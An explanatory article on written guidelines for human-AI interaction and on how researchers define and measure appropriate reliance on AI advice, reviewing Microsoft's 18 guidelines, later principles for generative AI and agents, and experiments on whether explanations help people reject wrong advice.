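# Guidelines for human-AI interaction: who writes the rules for relying on AI, and whether they work

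## Kinds of written rules and what it means to rely on AI appropriately

Guidelines for human-AI interaction are written rules for people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, use them, or organise work around them. Many of the rules cover situations where a system gives advice and a person decides what to do with it, such as when the system flags a shadow on an X-ray, scores a loan application or drafts an answer. The advice is usually good, but sometimes it is wrong, and the person may have no easy way to tell. These rules are meant to help people use the good advice and set aside the bad.

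Researchers and organisations disagree about where the rules for relying on AI should come from. Some researchers draw general advice for designers from what experts already know. Professional bodies and employers write their own rules for the work they oversee. Computer scientists have tried to learn rules from records of cases where AI systems and their users go wrong, and some organisations prefer to build the rules into the workflow so that users don't have to remember them. Comparing these approaches requires a definition of good use of AI advice, and researchers have not agreed on one.

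### Who each rule is for

Design guidelines are for the people who build AI products. One example is "Make clear what the system can do", from a set that Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2019. Designers can follow it in many ways, such as adding a line to the start screen or a page of examples, and users may never learn that the guideline exists.

A reliance rule sets out when a user should accept, check or ignore a system's output. Photographers have had one for decades. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), a paper on when explanations of AI advice help, gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can err in unusual scenes such as snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers often override it there. The written rule would be to set the exposure manually in snow. The paper also has a rule that depends on the advice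 rather than the scene. If a system very rarely raises a false alarm, users should accept its positive findings and scrutinise only the negative ones.

A workflow rule is for an organisation or its software to carry out. A hospital might, for example, send every scan on which the AI and the first radiologist disagree to a second radiologist. The camera rule becomes a workflow rule if the camera itself detects snow and hands the exposure setting to the photographer. Fok notes that this automated version resembles a scheme for delegating cases between human and machine. The same knowledge about where a system errs can go into either kind of rule, but a reliance rule needs the user to act on it, and the user may forget it or think they know better. The camera's workflow rule instead depends on the software recognising the snow.

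### How experiments measure reliance

Reliance is a behavior and trust is an attitude, and one can occur without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option.

Appropriate reliance usually means following AI advice when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, is one cause of over-reliance, but people can also over-rely because they have no evidence that the advice is wrong. Complementary performance means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

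The simplest experiment puts the task and the advice on the screen together and counts how often participants go along with right and wrong advice. The trouble is that a participant who agrees with a correct AI may have known the answer anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore borrowed a design from older research on human advisers. Participants first answer alone, then see the advice, then give a final answer. Cases where the first answer already matches the advice drop out, because nobody can tell from them whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Two ratios remain:

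- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person began wrong and received right advice, the share in which they switched to it.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person began right and received wrong advice, the share in which they kept their own answer.

A perfect score is 1 on both. In their experiment, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple text classifier. The classifier was generally right 86% of the time, but the researchers picked the 16 test reviews so that it was right on half of them. Participants who saw only the advice switched to it in 30% of the cases where they should have, and kept their own right answer in 72% of the cases where the advice was wrong. A second group also saw the words that drove the classifier's verdict highlighted. Switching rose to 39%, a borderline significant difference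 (p = 0.05), while self-reliance barely changed, at 69%. Neither group was significantly more accurate with advice than without it, so there was no complementary performance.

The method may partly explain the low switching rates. As Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge, people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. At work, few people write down their own answer before they look at the AI's.

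Researchers also count the same behaviour in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found three schemes in use. Ten studies used what they call the traditional view, which looks at the advice and the final answer. Another ten used the two ratios above, the "appropriateness" view. The remaining two used a "dominance" view, which asks whether the technology's influence did good or harm. With a right-or-wrong first answer, advice and final answer there are eight possible outcomes, and the labels diverge:

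| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | – | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | – | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
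| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | – | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | – | beneficial reliance |

If a person starts with a wrong answer and then accepts correct advice from an AI, this counts as appropriate reliance under one scheme and as "beneficial over-reliance" under another. If the AI's wrong advice confirms a person's wrong initial answer, this counts as over-reliance under the traditional view but is not counted at all under the second. Two studies may therefore report different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

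The evidence is thin in other ways too. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI instead of running one. Nearly all the measures assume that an answer is right or wrong and that the user accepts or rejects it. Raees and Papangelis point out that this is a poor fit for generative AI, because its output often has no single correct version.

### What a reliance rule can gain

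Suppose 30 out of 100 cases form a region, meaning a describable group of cases, such as night-time images, in which the AI or the person is unusually good or bad. In this region, the AI gets 15 cases right and the unaided person gets 21. The AI gets 65 of the other 70 right. Someone who always accepts the AI's answer gets 65 + 15 = 80 right. If they are given a reliance rule to decide for themselves in the region and always follow it, they get 65 + 21 = 86. If they follow it half the time and accept the AI's answer otherwise, they get 65 + 10.5 + 7.5 = 83.

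The general form is easy to derive. Let a region hold a share p of all cases, let a be the AI's accuracy there and h the person's, and let c be how often users follow the rule. Accepting the AI throughout earns p × a from that region. A user who decides alone with frequency c, and accepts the AI the rest of the time, earns p × (c × h + (1 − c) × a). Subtract the first from the second, add up over all regions that have a rule, and the gain over always accepting the AI is:

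**gain = sum over regions of p × c × (h − a)**

In the example, c is 1, so the result is 0.3 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.06, or six cases in a hundred. If c were one half, it would be three in a hundred.

Because the terms multiply, a rule must meet several conditions at once. The region it describes must reflect a real pattern of errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones. If all the errors are random, no written description will pick them out, and the best policy is to rely on either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate on average. Algorithms can search a system's past errors for candidate regions. The region must also be big enough to matter. With the same gap in accuracy, a region that holds 2% of cases would add less than half a correct decision per hundred cases. Within the region, the person must be more accurate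 than the AI, and the AI doing badly there doesn't guarantee this. If the person were right on only 40% of the night-time images, following the rule faithfully would mean three fewer correct decisions. Finally, users have to follow the rule.

One assumption carries a lot of weight here. The formula treats following the rule as unrelated to who is right on the particular case. To see what hangs on it, suppose every answer is a yes or a no, that the person is right 70% of the time outside the region as well, and that the answers overlap like this:

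| | In the region | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 10 | 47 |
| Only the person right | 11 | 2 |
| Only the AI right | 5 | 18 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 3 |

Users who follow the rule on 15 of the 30 regional cases all have the same compliance rate, but their results depend on which 15 they choose. A user who chooses blindly can expect 83 right answers overall. A user who can tell when they know better, and decides alone on all 11 cases where only they are right and none of the five where only the AI is right, gets 91, more than by following the rule every time. A user who makes the opposite choices on those 16 cases gets 75.

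*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version of this for yes-or-no decisions. If an AI is right on seven cases in ten and a person accepts seven of its ten recommendations, final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven they accept. Someone who can't tell good recommendations from bad can expect 58%, and can't expect to beat the AI however many recommendations they accept. A good reliance rule provides some of that missing ability. For example, a user can apply a rule about night-time images by recognizing that an image was taken at night, without knowing which of those images the AI gets wrong.

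h is the accuracy of a person deciding alone. Using it involves a smaller assumption, that a user who has already seen the AI's answer can still decide independently, which may not be true.

### Why the outcome is a poor judge

A user who follows the rule perfectly gets 86. In five of the regional cases only the AI is right, and by the usual definition the user under-relied each time. In two cases elsewhere, the user gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, which counts as over-reliance. Their relative self-reliance is therefore 11 out of 13, or 85%, and their relative AI reliance is 18 out of 23, or 78%. Yet no policy does better if the region is all that anyone can observe in advance. The scores are below 100% because the definition depends on facts that come out afterwards.

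Fok calls this outcome-graded reliance and objects that it makes appropriateness a matter of luck. Seeing the best doctor in the world would be inappropriate if the treatment happened to fail. It can also lead to opposite verdicts on identical decisions. If two loan applications are the same in every detail and the AI predicts repayment for both, but one borrower defaults, then accepting the advice was appropriate in one case and not in the other. The alternative is strategy-graded reliance, which makes it appropriate to accept the AI's answer when the AI is expected to do better than the person. By this standard, someone who is right 60% of the time and unsure of the answer should defer to a system that is right 99.999% of the time, and is not at fault when the system errs.

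If users base this expectation only on average past performance, they will always choose the same party's answer, and the pair can never beat the better of the two. Complementary performance requires more specific information, such as features of the case, which a reliance rule can give the user. Even then, the strategy can fail if people misjudge how good they are compared with the AI.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that researchers can call a participant's decision flawed only if they show that the participant had enough information to work out a better one, including how the experiment would score the answer. Taking an umbrella after seeing a forecast, for example, is not a bad decision just because it stays dry. Of 39 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions that found fault with people's choices, only 10 met this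 condition for at least one group of participants. This is a reason for caution with the whole literature on over-reliance, since much of what looks like human error may come from participants guessing at parts of the task that the experimenter did not specify.

### Relying at the wrong rate, or on the wrong cases

The outcome-based definition also produces a contradiction. In many experiments the human-AI team beats the person alone but not the AI alone, which suggests that people should have relied on the AI more. But researchers often find that the team lost most of its points by accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should have relied on it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the word "reliance" covers two different failures.

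Their framework defines the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when its answer differs from their own. It then compares the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who has the same information and must choose between the two answers. The baseline is what this decision-maker would earn by always siding with the same party, whether human or AI, and the benchmark is what they would earn by making the best choice in each case. The difference between the two is the most that combining human and AI could add. The rational decision-maker's reliance level is the appropriate one, so people above it over-rely and people below it under-rely.

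The last step separates the failures by imagining a rational decision-maker who must accept the AI exactly as often as the real person did but can choose the cases. The gap between this decision-maker's performance and the benchmark is reliance loss, which comes from relying on the AI at the wrong rate. Any further loss by the real person is discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell cases where the AI is the better bet from cases where it is not.

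In the example with 100 cases, if the region is the only thing anyone can observe, the baseline is 80 and the benchmark is 86. The person and the AI disagree on 36 cases, 16 in the region and 20 elsewhere. The rational decision-maker sides with the AI on the 20, a reliance level of 56%. Someone who follows the rule half the time keeps their own answer in eight of the regional disagreements and sides with the AI in the other 28, or 78%. They over-rely and get 83. A rational decision-maker held to 78% would also get 83, so all of the shortfall is reliance loss. Another person keeps their own answer on 16 disagreements, the right number, but picks eight at random in the region and eight elsewhere. They gain three cases in the region, lose more than six outside it, and finish at about 77, worse than if they had accepted all the AI's answers. Since their reliance level matches the rational decision-maker's,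 the whole loss is discrimination loss.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments, all with AI systems from 2021 or earlier. The most telling is one by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams achieved complementary performance, but explaining the AI's answers did not improve it, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely. The re-analysis found that people did over-rely, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. The second experiment, on fake hotel reviews, was poorly suited to studying complementary performance because the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational user would have gained only marginally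 from consulting them. In the third, on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, asking people for their own judgement first brought their rate of reliance closer to the right level but made them slightly worse at telling when to rely on the AI.

The evidence comes from only three experiments, and the benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is unique. The main calculation assumes the data are fully representative, which overstates what a rational user could achieve, though a more conservative estimate supported the same conclusions. Even so, rule writers need to distinguish how often people rely on AI from whether they rely on it in the right cases. A rule such as "Be sceptical of the AI" can only change how often they rely on it. If most of the loss comes from relying on it in the wrong cases, as in the Bansal experiment, rule writers need to specify which cases call for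 reliance.

### The clinical objection

All of these measures are based on the assumption that the AI and the person answer the same question and that the AI's value lies in improving the answer. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) reject that assumption for much of medicine. They argue that research on clinical decision support has focused too narrowly on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance (TRAP), and that these don't capture how AI fails or helps clinicians.

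Part of the complaint is that clinicians do not simply accept or reject AI recommendations. They may take one element of a treatment recommendation and leave the rest, depending on how urgent the case is. The AI's recommendation may also arrive at a different point in an experiment than on the ward, where even an accurate recommendation is useless if it appears after the doctor has entered the order. A bigger problem for the definitions above is that the AI's task is often a small part of what the clinician is trying to do. An experimenter who sees a wrong AI diagnosis sway a doctor records over-reliance, but in practice the same diagnosis might lead the doctor to order another test or an early follow-up, which might benefit the patient. AI can also be useful for more than making the decision, as when clinicians use its explanation to talk a patient through a choice or justify it to a colleague.

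This position paper does not measure how often wrong advice helps patients, and extra tests have costs. But the objection limits what a hospital can learn from the formula. In the formula, h and a count right answers to the AI's question. A rule could raise that count without helping any patients, and a rule that does help patients might not raise it. Sivaraman and colleagues would not abandon reliance measures entirely. They want experiments that resemble the clinician's real work, such as asking radiologists to write their diagnosis as free text, as they would for a patient, instead of ticking whether they agree with the machine.

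## General design guidelines drawn from expert knowledge, and their effects

One way to write rules for human-AI interaction is to summarize what designers and researchers already know in a list that any product team can use. The best-known list comes from Microsoft. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condensed two decades of advice into 18 guidelines.

They start by arguing that AI products struggle with two long-standing aims of interface design. One is consistency, so that the same action always has the same result, and the other is preventing errors. Autocomplete may suggest different words after an update, a search engine may show two people different results for the same query, and any system that works from probabilities will make some mistakes. Researchers had been publishing advice on these problems for over 20 years, but it was scattered across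 many academic communities, often as a suggestion near the end of a paper about something else. Designers who found it couldn't easily tell whether a result about, say, medical decision support also held for film recommendations. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* web page quotes a practitioner's complaint: "There aren't any real rules and we don't have a lot of tools."

A short general list meets this need better than a collection of specialised papers. A team can apply it to a product that nobody has written rules for yet. Because each guideline describes something visible in the interface, the team can also check a design against the list before running an experiment with users. With the advice in one place, researchers also have a specific set of guidelines to test and correct.

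### From 168 recommendations to 18 guidelines

Amershi and colleagues worked in four phases. In the first, they gathered 168 candidate recommendations from industry guidelines, public articles and scholarly papers. Three team members grouped these into 35 concepts, then dropped those they judged too vague to design for ("build trust"), too tied to one kind of product ("establish that the bot is not human") or not specific to AI ("display output effectively"). They wrote up the remaining 20 as draft guidelines.

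The second phase adapted heuristic evaluation, an inexpensive usability method in which evaluators look for places where an interface breaks a list of rules, to test the list itself. Eleven team members spent an hour looking for places where 13 AI products or features followed or broke the 20 draft guidelines. They merged drafts that overlapped and cut some that produced few or no examples, including the advice to be "especially conservative in the beginning", which they considered important but hard to see in an interface. They also decided that each guideline should be a rule of action of about three to ten words, starting with a verb and followed by one sentence of clarification. It should contain no conjunctions, so that a designer can say clearly whether a product follows it. A draft about efficient "invocation, correction, and dismissal" therefore became three guidelines. After these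 changes, the list had 18 guidelines.

For the third phase, the team recruited 49 practitioners with at least a year's experience in human-computer interaction and assigned each a feature of a popular product they already knew. The 20 products came from ten categories, such as email, navigation and voice assistants, with two in each. The practitioners looked for examples of every guideline and rated how clearly the product followed or broke it. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, the researchers had 785 examples: 313 applications, 277 violations, 89 neutral cases and 106 in which the practitioner said the guideline did not apply. Nearly every guideline turned up in every category. Products broke the guidelines almost as often as they followed them, so the list was more than a description of what companies already did.

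The practitioners also confused some guidelines with each other. The team reworded nine guidelines and, in the fourth phase, asked 11 experts to compare the old and new versions. The experts preferred the new wording for all but one, although five still found it hard to tell guideline 1 from guideline 2.

The final list follows the course of a user's experience with a product:

| Stage | Guidelines | What the designer should do |
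|---|---|---|
| Initially | 1–2 | Tell users what the system can do and how well it does it |
| During interaction | 3–6 | Fit the timing and content to what the user is doing, respect social norms, avoid reinforcing social biases |
| When wrong | 7–11 | Make the system easy to call up, dismiss and correct; do less when unsure what the user wants; explain the system's behaviour |
| Over time | 12–18 | Remember recent interactions, learn from the user, change cautiously, invite feedback, show what effect the user's actions will have, offer overall settings, announce changes |

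### The guidelines closest to reliance

Most of the 18 guidelines are about making a product convenient and controllable, but four relate more directly to whether people accept the right advice.

Guidelines 1 and 2 began as a single item, "Set appropriate expectations". Guideline 1 now covers what the system can do, and guideline 2 covers how often it may make mistakes. An activity tracker follows the first if it lists everything it measures. One practitioner said a music app followed the second because it introduced its suggestions with "we think you'll like". That wording is little help to someone deciding how far to trust a suggestion, and even if they knew the exact error rate, they still wouldn't know which suggestions to doubt.

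Under Guideline 10 ("Scope services when in doubt"), the system should ask or do less when it is unsure what the user wants. For example, autocomplete can offer three or four words instead of inserting one. Guideline 11 ("Make clear why the system did what it did") gives users access to an explanation, which might help them spot a bad reason behind a wrong answer. Guidelines 2 and 11 were among those that products in the study broke much more often than they followed.

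None of the 18 guidelines leads directly to a rule for relying on AI. The draft that came closest, out of 20, was about "informing the user when to take control", and another was about handing a task over to a person when the situation called for it. In the second phase, the team found few examples of either, decided that both were instances of guideline 10, and removed them as separate items.

The final version of guideline 10 covers uncertainty about the user's goals, so the merger left out cases where the goal is clear but the system may still be wrong, as when a doctor asks a diagnostic system for a diagnosis. The shortage of examples is also weak evidence that the draft was redundant, because the team was inspecting products such as email filters, photo organisers and a shopping site, where people seldom have to take over at a particular moment. Amershi and colleagues expected semi-autonomous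 vehicles, robot-assisted surgery and financial systems to need specialised guidelines, and one of the most important messages in a semi-autonomous car is the one telling the driver to take the wheel.

Eric Horvitz, one of the team, had proposed in 1999 that a system should choose its actions by weighing costs, benefits and uncertainties. The team also left this principle out, because it concerns how engineers build the model and the team preferred guidelines whose effects an inspector can see.

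### Longer lists and newer ones

Google published its People + AI Guidebook at about the same time, in May 2019. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2020) counts 113 guidelines in it, compared with 18 in Microsoft's set and 59 in one that Apple released the following month. Google organised its advice around what developers have to think about: user needs, data, users' mental models (their ideas of how the system works), explanation and trust, feedback and control, and errors. By 2023, the Guidebook also included design patterns with good and bad examples, case studies, a workshop kit and a glossary (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023, *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*).

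Wright and colleagues sorted the guidelines from Microsoft, Google and Apple into one scheme to compare what each emphasised. Nearly 40% of Microsoft's were about expectations and mental models. Google gave much more space to training data and the training process, and Apple to things like showing several options or displaying the system's confidence. Wright and colleagues thought the emphases differed because Microsoft had drawn on academic research, Google on engineering and Apple on its own design culture. Only Microsoft had published an account of how it developed and tested its list. Some of the combined guidelines address reliance more directly than most of Microsoft's do, such as the advice to avoid showing results when confidence is low. But Wright and colleagues considered many of the guidelines aspirational, and worried that a few very large companies controlled them and might have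 reasons to emphasise different things from everyone else.

Newer lists cover generative AI and AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and act through other software. IBM used a version of Microsoft's test on its own list, *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2024). Eighteen IBM design practitioners examined nine commercial applications, looking for examples of each principle and for design choices specific to generative AI that the principles had missed.

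In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider the 2019 guidelines incomplete for agents because they were written mainly with bounded tasks such as search and recommendation in mind. They searched a large archive of computing research for work published since 2019, kept 106 of the 216 papers they found, and derived 14 principles, which they arranged in the same four stages. Some restate the older guidelines. "Set Accurate Expectations" recombines what Microsoft had split into guidelines 1 and 2. Others are new, such as the principle that designers should actively prevent unhealthy dependency, for example by removing flattery and exaggerated claims about what the agent can do.

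Two of the 14 principles matter especially for reliance. One has the user and the agent negotiate control as the task and its risks change, and lets the user override the agent at any point. Users would still have to work out when to override it. The other puts consistent behaviour ahead of accuracy, on the grounds that people can adapt to systematic errors but not to random ones. Schemmer and colleagues drew the same distinction, but Zhu and colleagues take it much further. A developer who followed their principle would sometimes choose the less accurate of two agents because its mistakes were easier to learn. That choice helps only if users learn the pattern and can do better than the agent on the cases it gets wrong.

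*A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (2026) lists eight principles for the workplace, each with more concrete criteria. Its authors concluded that no single approach suits every case, and cautioned that their workshop participants might not be typical of business users.

The newer lists cover more ground, but they rest on much the same kind of evidence. Zhu and colleagues, for example, refined their principles by having three team members apply them to existing agents. This shows whether trained people can recognise a principle in a product, but the principle may not change how users behave.

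### What users think of products that follow the guidelines

Microsoft calls its guidelines "evidence-based best practices". The 2019 study provides evidence that practitioners could find examples of the guidelines in many kinds of product and could mostly understand the wording. Products that broke a guideline counted as evidence of its relevance as much as products that followed it. The study didn't measure decisions people made with AI advice, so the results can't show that the guidelines improve reliance.

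Four years later, *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023) tested the guidelines with ordinary users. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, and two of those had helped write the guidelines. They ran a factorial survey for each of the 18 guidelines, in which participants read short scenarios that varied in a few details and then answered questions about them. Each participant read about two fictional office products that were identical except that one followed the guideline and the other broke it. Some participants read that both products worked well most of the time, and others that they only sometimes did. Participants rated each product for trust, perceived quality and feelings such as control and security, and said which one they would rather use.

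The researchers collected 1,300 responses through a crowdsourcing site. Two of the surveys failed because participants missed the intended difference between the products or understood it differently. In one of these, on guideline 2, the product that followed the guideline offered designs "you might like", and the other offered designs "you will like". Of 60 participants, 22 could not tell the two apart ("Are you trolling me?" one asked), and another 20 noticed the different word but didn't read it as a sign of how well the product might perform. This leaves no result for the guideline that deals most directly with how often a system is wrong. In 2019 a practitioner had accepted very similar wording, in the music app, as a clear application of guideline 2, so a design can evidently be judged to follow the guideline even when users learn nothing from it.

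In the 16 surveys that worked, 904 of the 1,043 participants whose answers the researchers kept, or 87%, preferred the product that followed the guideline. Li and colleagues also measured effect sizes with generalised eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the guideline accounts for. They treated anything below 0.02 as negligible and anything from 0.26 up as large. Some of the results were:

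| Guideline | Difference between the two products | Preferred the one that followed it | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, correction | Users could or couldn't edit a suggested slide layout | 93% | Control 0.32, trust 0.20 |
| 6, social bias | Image searches for CEOs and doctors showed varied people, or no women or people of colour | 94% | Feeling productive 0.30, perceived performance 0.26 |
| 10, doubt | When unsure, autocomplete listed options or inserted its best guess | 94% | Control 0.20, trust 0.09 |
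| 11, explanation | An explanation was or wasn't available | 98% | Perceived performance 0.15, trust 0.14 |
| 1, capability | A speech coach listed what it would comment on, or promised to improve the user's style | 86% | Small, none statistically significant |
| 4, relevance | Definitions of acronyms came from the user's workplace or from a standard dictionary | 61% | None above 0.02 |

Guideline 9 had the largest effect that Li and colleagues discuss, which was on control, and guideline 4 had the weakest results. Many people who preferred the standard dictionary feared that the tailored definitions would be too limiting. Each survey used its own product and scenario, so the table is not a ranking, and the researchers warn against using these results to compare guidelines.

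All of these results are about perceptions. Participants read a description and imagined using the product, and none of them received right or wrong advice. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which factorial surveys predicted real behaviour, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown this for the use of computer systems.

Some answers suggest that following a guideline could make reliance worse. Twelve participants expected the speech coach with the detailed description to give more detailed feedback, so a guideline meant to set accurate expectations may have raised them. In the survey on social norms, 13 people liked a writing assistant that bluntly said "You made a mistake", and some took its tone as a sign of confidence.

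The most awkward result is for guideline 11, whose scenario mentioned that an explanation was available but never showed one. People still trusted that product more, and the gain in trust was larger when the product worked less well. Li and colleagues suggest that explanations might soften the effects of poor performance, which a company may well want. But that would work against appropriate reliance, because users of a poorer product have more reason to be wary. The difference was very small and the scenarios described poor performance only vaguely, so this is weak evidence. Li and colleagues also warn that people may over-trust a system simply because it offers explanations.

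### What product teams do with guidelines

Guidelines can affect users only through the teams that build products. Yildirim and colleagues interviewed 31 designers, user researchers and product managers who had used Google's Guidebook. They came from 23 teams in 14 organisations, and 16 of them worked at Google. They had often used the Guidebook to change how their colleagues thought about AI, though the interviewers had mainly expected to hear about design decisions. They taught themselves from it and built courses and talks around it. It gave them a common vocabulary with engineers, and an authority to cite when someone dismissed a recommendation as personal taste. One user researcher brought it to a meeting with data scientists, who wanted to know how far interview findings would generalise.

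The interviews also show the limits of general guidelines. Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own internal guidelines, using the Guidebook as a benchmark. A designer in medical diagnosis said the team would have to pick out what was relevant and adapt it, however good such a resource was. Another wanted examples from medical imaging, because medicine in general was too broad.

Many also wanted help earlier, when deciding whether a feature was worth building. One product manager described a data science team that was trying to predict when the last relevant search result would load. User research then showed that people only looked at the first three results.

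Participants generally thought that the Guidebook had improved their products, but several had trouble measuring the improvement. The measures they mentioned were adoption, satisfaction, engagement, task completion and speed. They usually learned that something was wrong when people didn't adopt a feature, distrusted it or reported errors. Over-reliance may not show up in any of these ways. Someone who accepts a wrong answer without noticing has completed the task quickly and is probably satisfied, so a team could improve every number it tracks while over-reliance gets worse. The participants had also chosen to use the Guidebook, and none of them were engineers or data scientists, so their good opinion of it is weak evidence that it works.

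In *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022) looked at why guidelines are hard to carry out. They analysed 280 guidelines from industry and found that these cover the training data, the model and the user's understanding of it, as well as the interface. An inspector can check Microsoft's 18 guidelines by looking at a screen, but much of the work of meeting them happens elsewhere. In conventional software development, designers specify what users will see and engineers build it, and neither group needs to know much about the other's work. With AI they do. To follow guideline 2, for example, a designer needs to know how often the model is wrong, and probably on what. The researchers also interviewed 21 professionals in 14 organisations and found that projects rarely began with users' needs. Designers were more often trying to build an experience around something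 the AI could already do. In the more successful teams, designers and engineers put off committing to a solution and shared rough technical details that they would normally have kept to themselves.

### Explanations as the hard case

Guideline 11, which calls for explanations, is the best one for studying how a general guideline affects reliance, because researchers have long tested explanations in experiments that score people's decisions. Explanations are meant to help people notice when the system's reasons are bad and reject its answer.

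The older results, from simple prediction systems, gave this hope little support. In Schemmer's hotel-review experiment, for example, the highlighted words did not help people resist wrong advice. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) lists several experiments in which people who saw feature-based explanations accepted wrong predictions more often than people who saw only the prediction. Feature-based explanations show how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction.

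Large language models (LLMs), which generate text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT, have changed the question somewhat because they usually give supporting details for an answer without being asked. These details are reasons to believe the answer, but they don't necessarily reflect how the model arrived at it, so a chatbot can explain an answer at length without meeting guideline 11 as Microsoft worded it.

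In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations and sources affect reliance in an experiment with 308 people. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional LLM, whose responses the researchers had prepared in advance with real systems. The researchers varied whether the LLM's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but the evidence for this is weak because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction.

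Experiments published in 2026 mostly suggest that explaining an AI's answers does little to improve people's accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% and then to 48.8%, while their confidence rose. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. If it was nearly as accurate on these questions, most people would have done better by accepting its answers more often, but the explanations didn't persuade them to. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations did make people rely on the AI more, but much of the increase came on cases where the AI was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were the best at telling whether it was right, and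 overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups. The analysis that separated right and wrong predictions was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The researchers asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed. Agreement therefore did not make the advice more likely to be right, but people who saw it followed the advice more. Seeing disagreement made no difference. Separately, written explanations did improve accuracy this time.

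The improvement came even though people got no better at spotting errors. According to Mishra and colleagues, explanations made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. If the AI is usually right, following it more often is enough to raise accuracy. Suppose an AI gets 75 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and people accept 60% of its answers, whether right or wrong. They get 45 cases right by accepting correct answers and 10 by rejecting wrong ones, for a total of 55. If an explanation raises acceptance to 80% for both right and wrong answers, they get 65 cases right, but they also accept 20 wrong answers instead of 15. With an AI that is right in only half the cases, they would get 50 right at either acceptance rate. The same explanation can therefore look helpful in one experiment and useless in another, depending on how accurate the AI was. Mishra and colleagues also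 cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, in which AI assistance improved people's performance but adding explanations gave no further benefit.

Defenders of the guidelines can fairly reply that Guideline 11 leaves the form of the explanation open, and that the form matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues compared two forms in a study of 26 people who thought aloud as they worked on two prediction tasks. Feature-based explanations led to over-reliance. Example-based explanations showed two similar cases from the AI's training data, with both the AI's prediction and the correct answer. These reduced over-reliance, and people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The examples helped partly because they could reveal that the AI had been wrong on a similar case, so people could better tell good advice from bad. But the study was small, and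 most participants had graduate degrees and considerable experience with AI. An earlier experiment by Wang and Yin found example-based explanations less helpful than feature-based ones, so "use examples" is not a safe general rule either.

Explanations seem more promising when they help people check the answer. Chen and colleagues describe work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weigh the effort of going through an explanation against the ease of deferring to the AI. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research of this kind as showing that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. This would fit the results for sources in Kim's experiment, since a link lets readers check a claim, while a fluent paragraph from the same system gives them nothing to check it against. It also suggests that one of the newer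 principles for agents has the wrong focus. Zhu and colleagues advise designers to adjust the depth of an explanation to the task and the user's expertise, but a deeper explanation may be no easier to verify.

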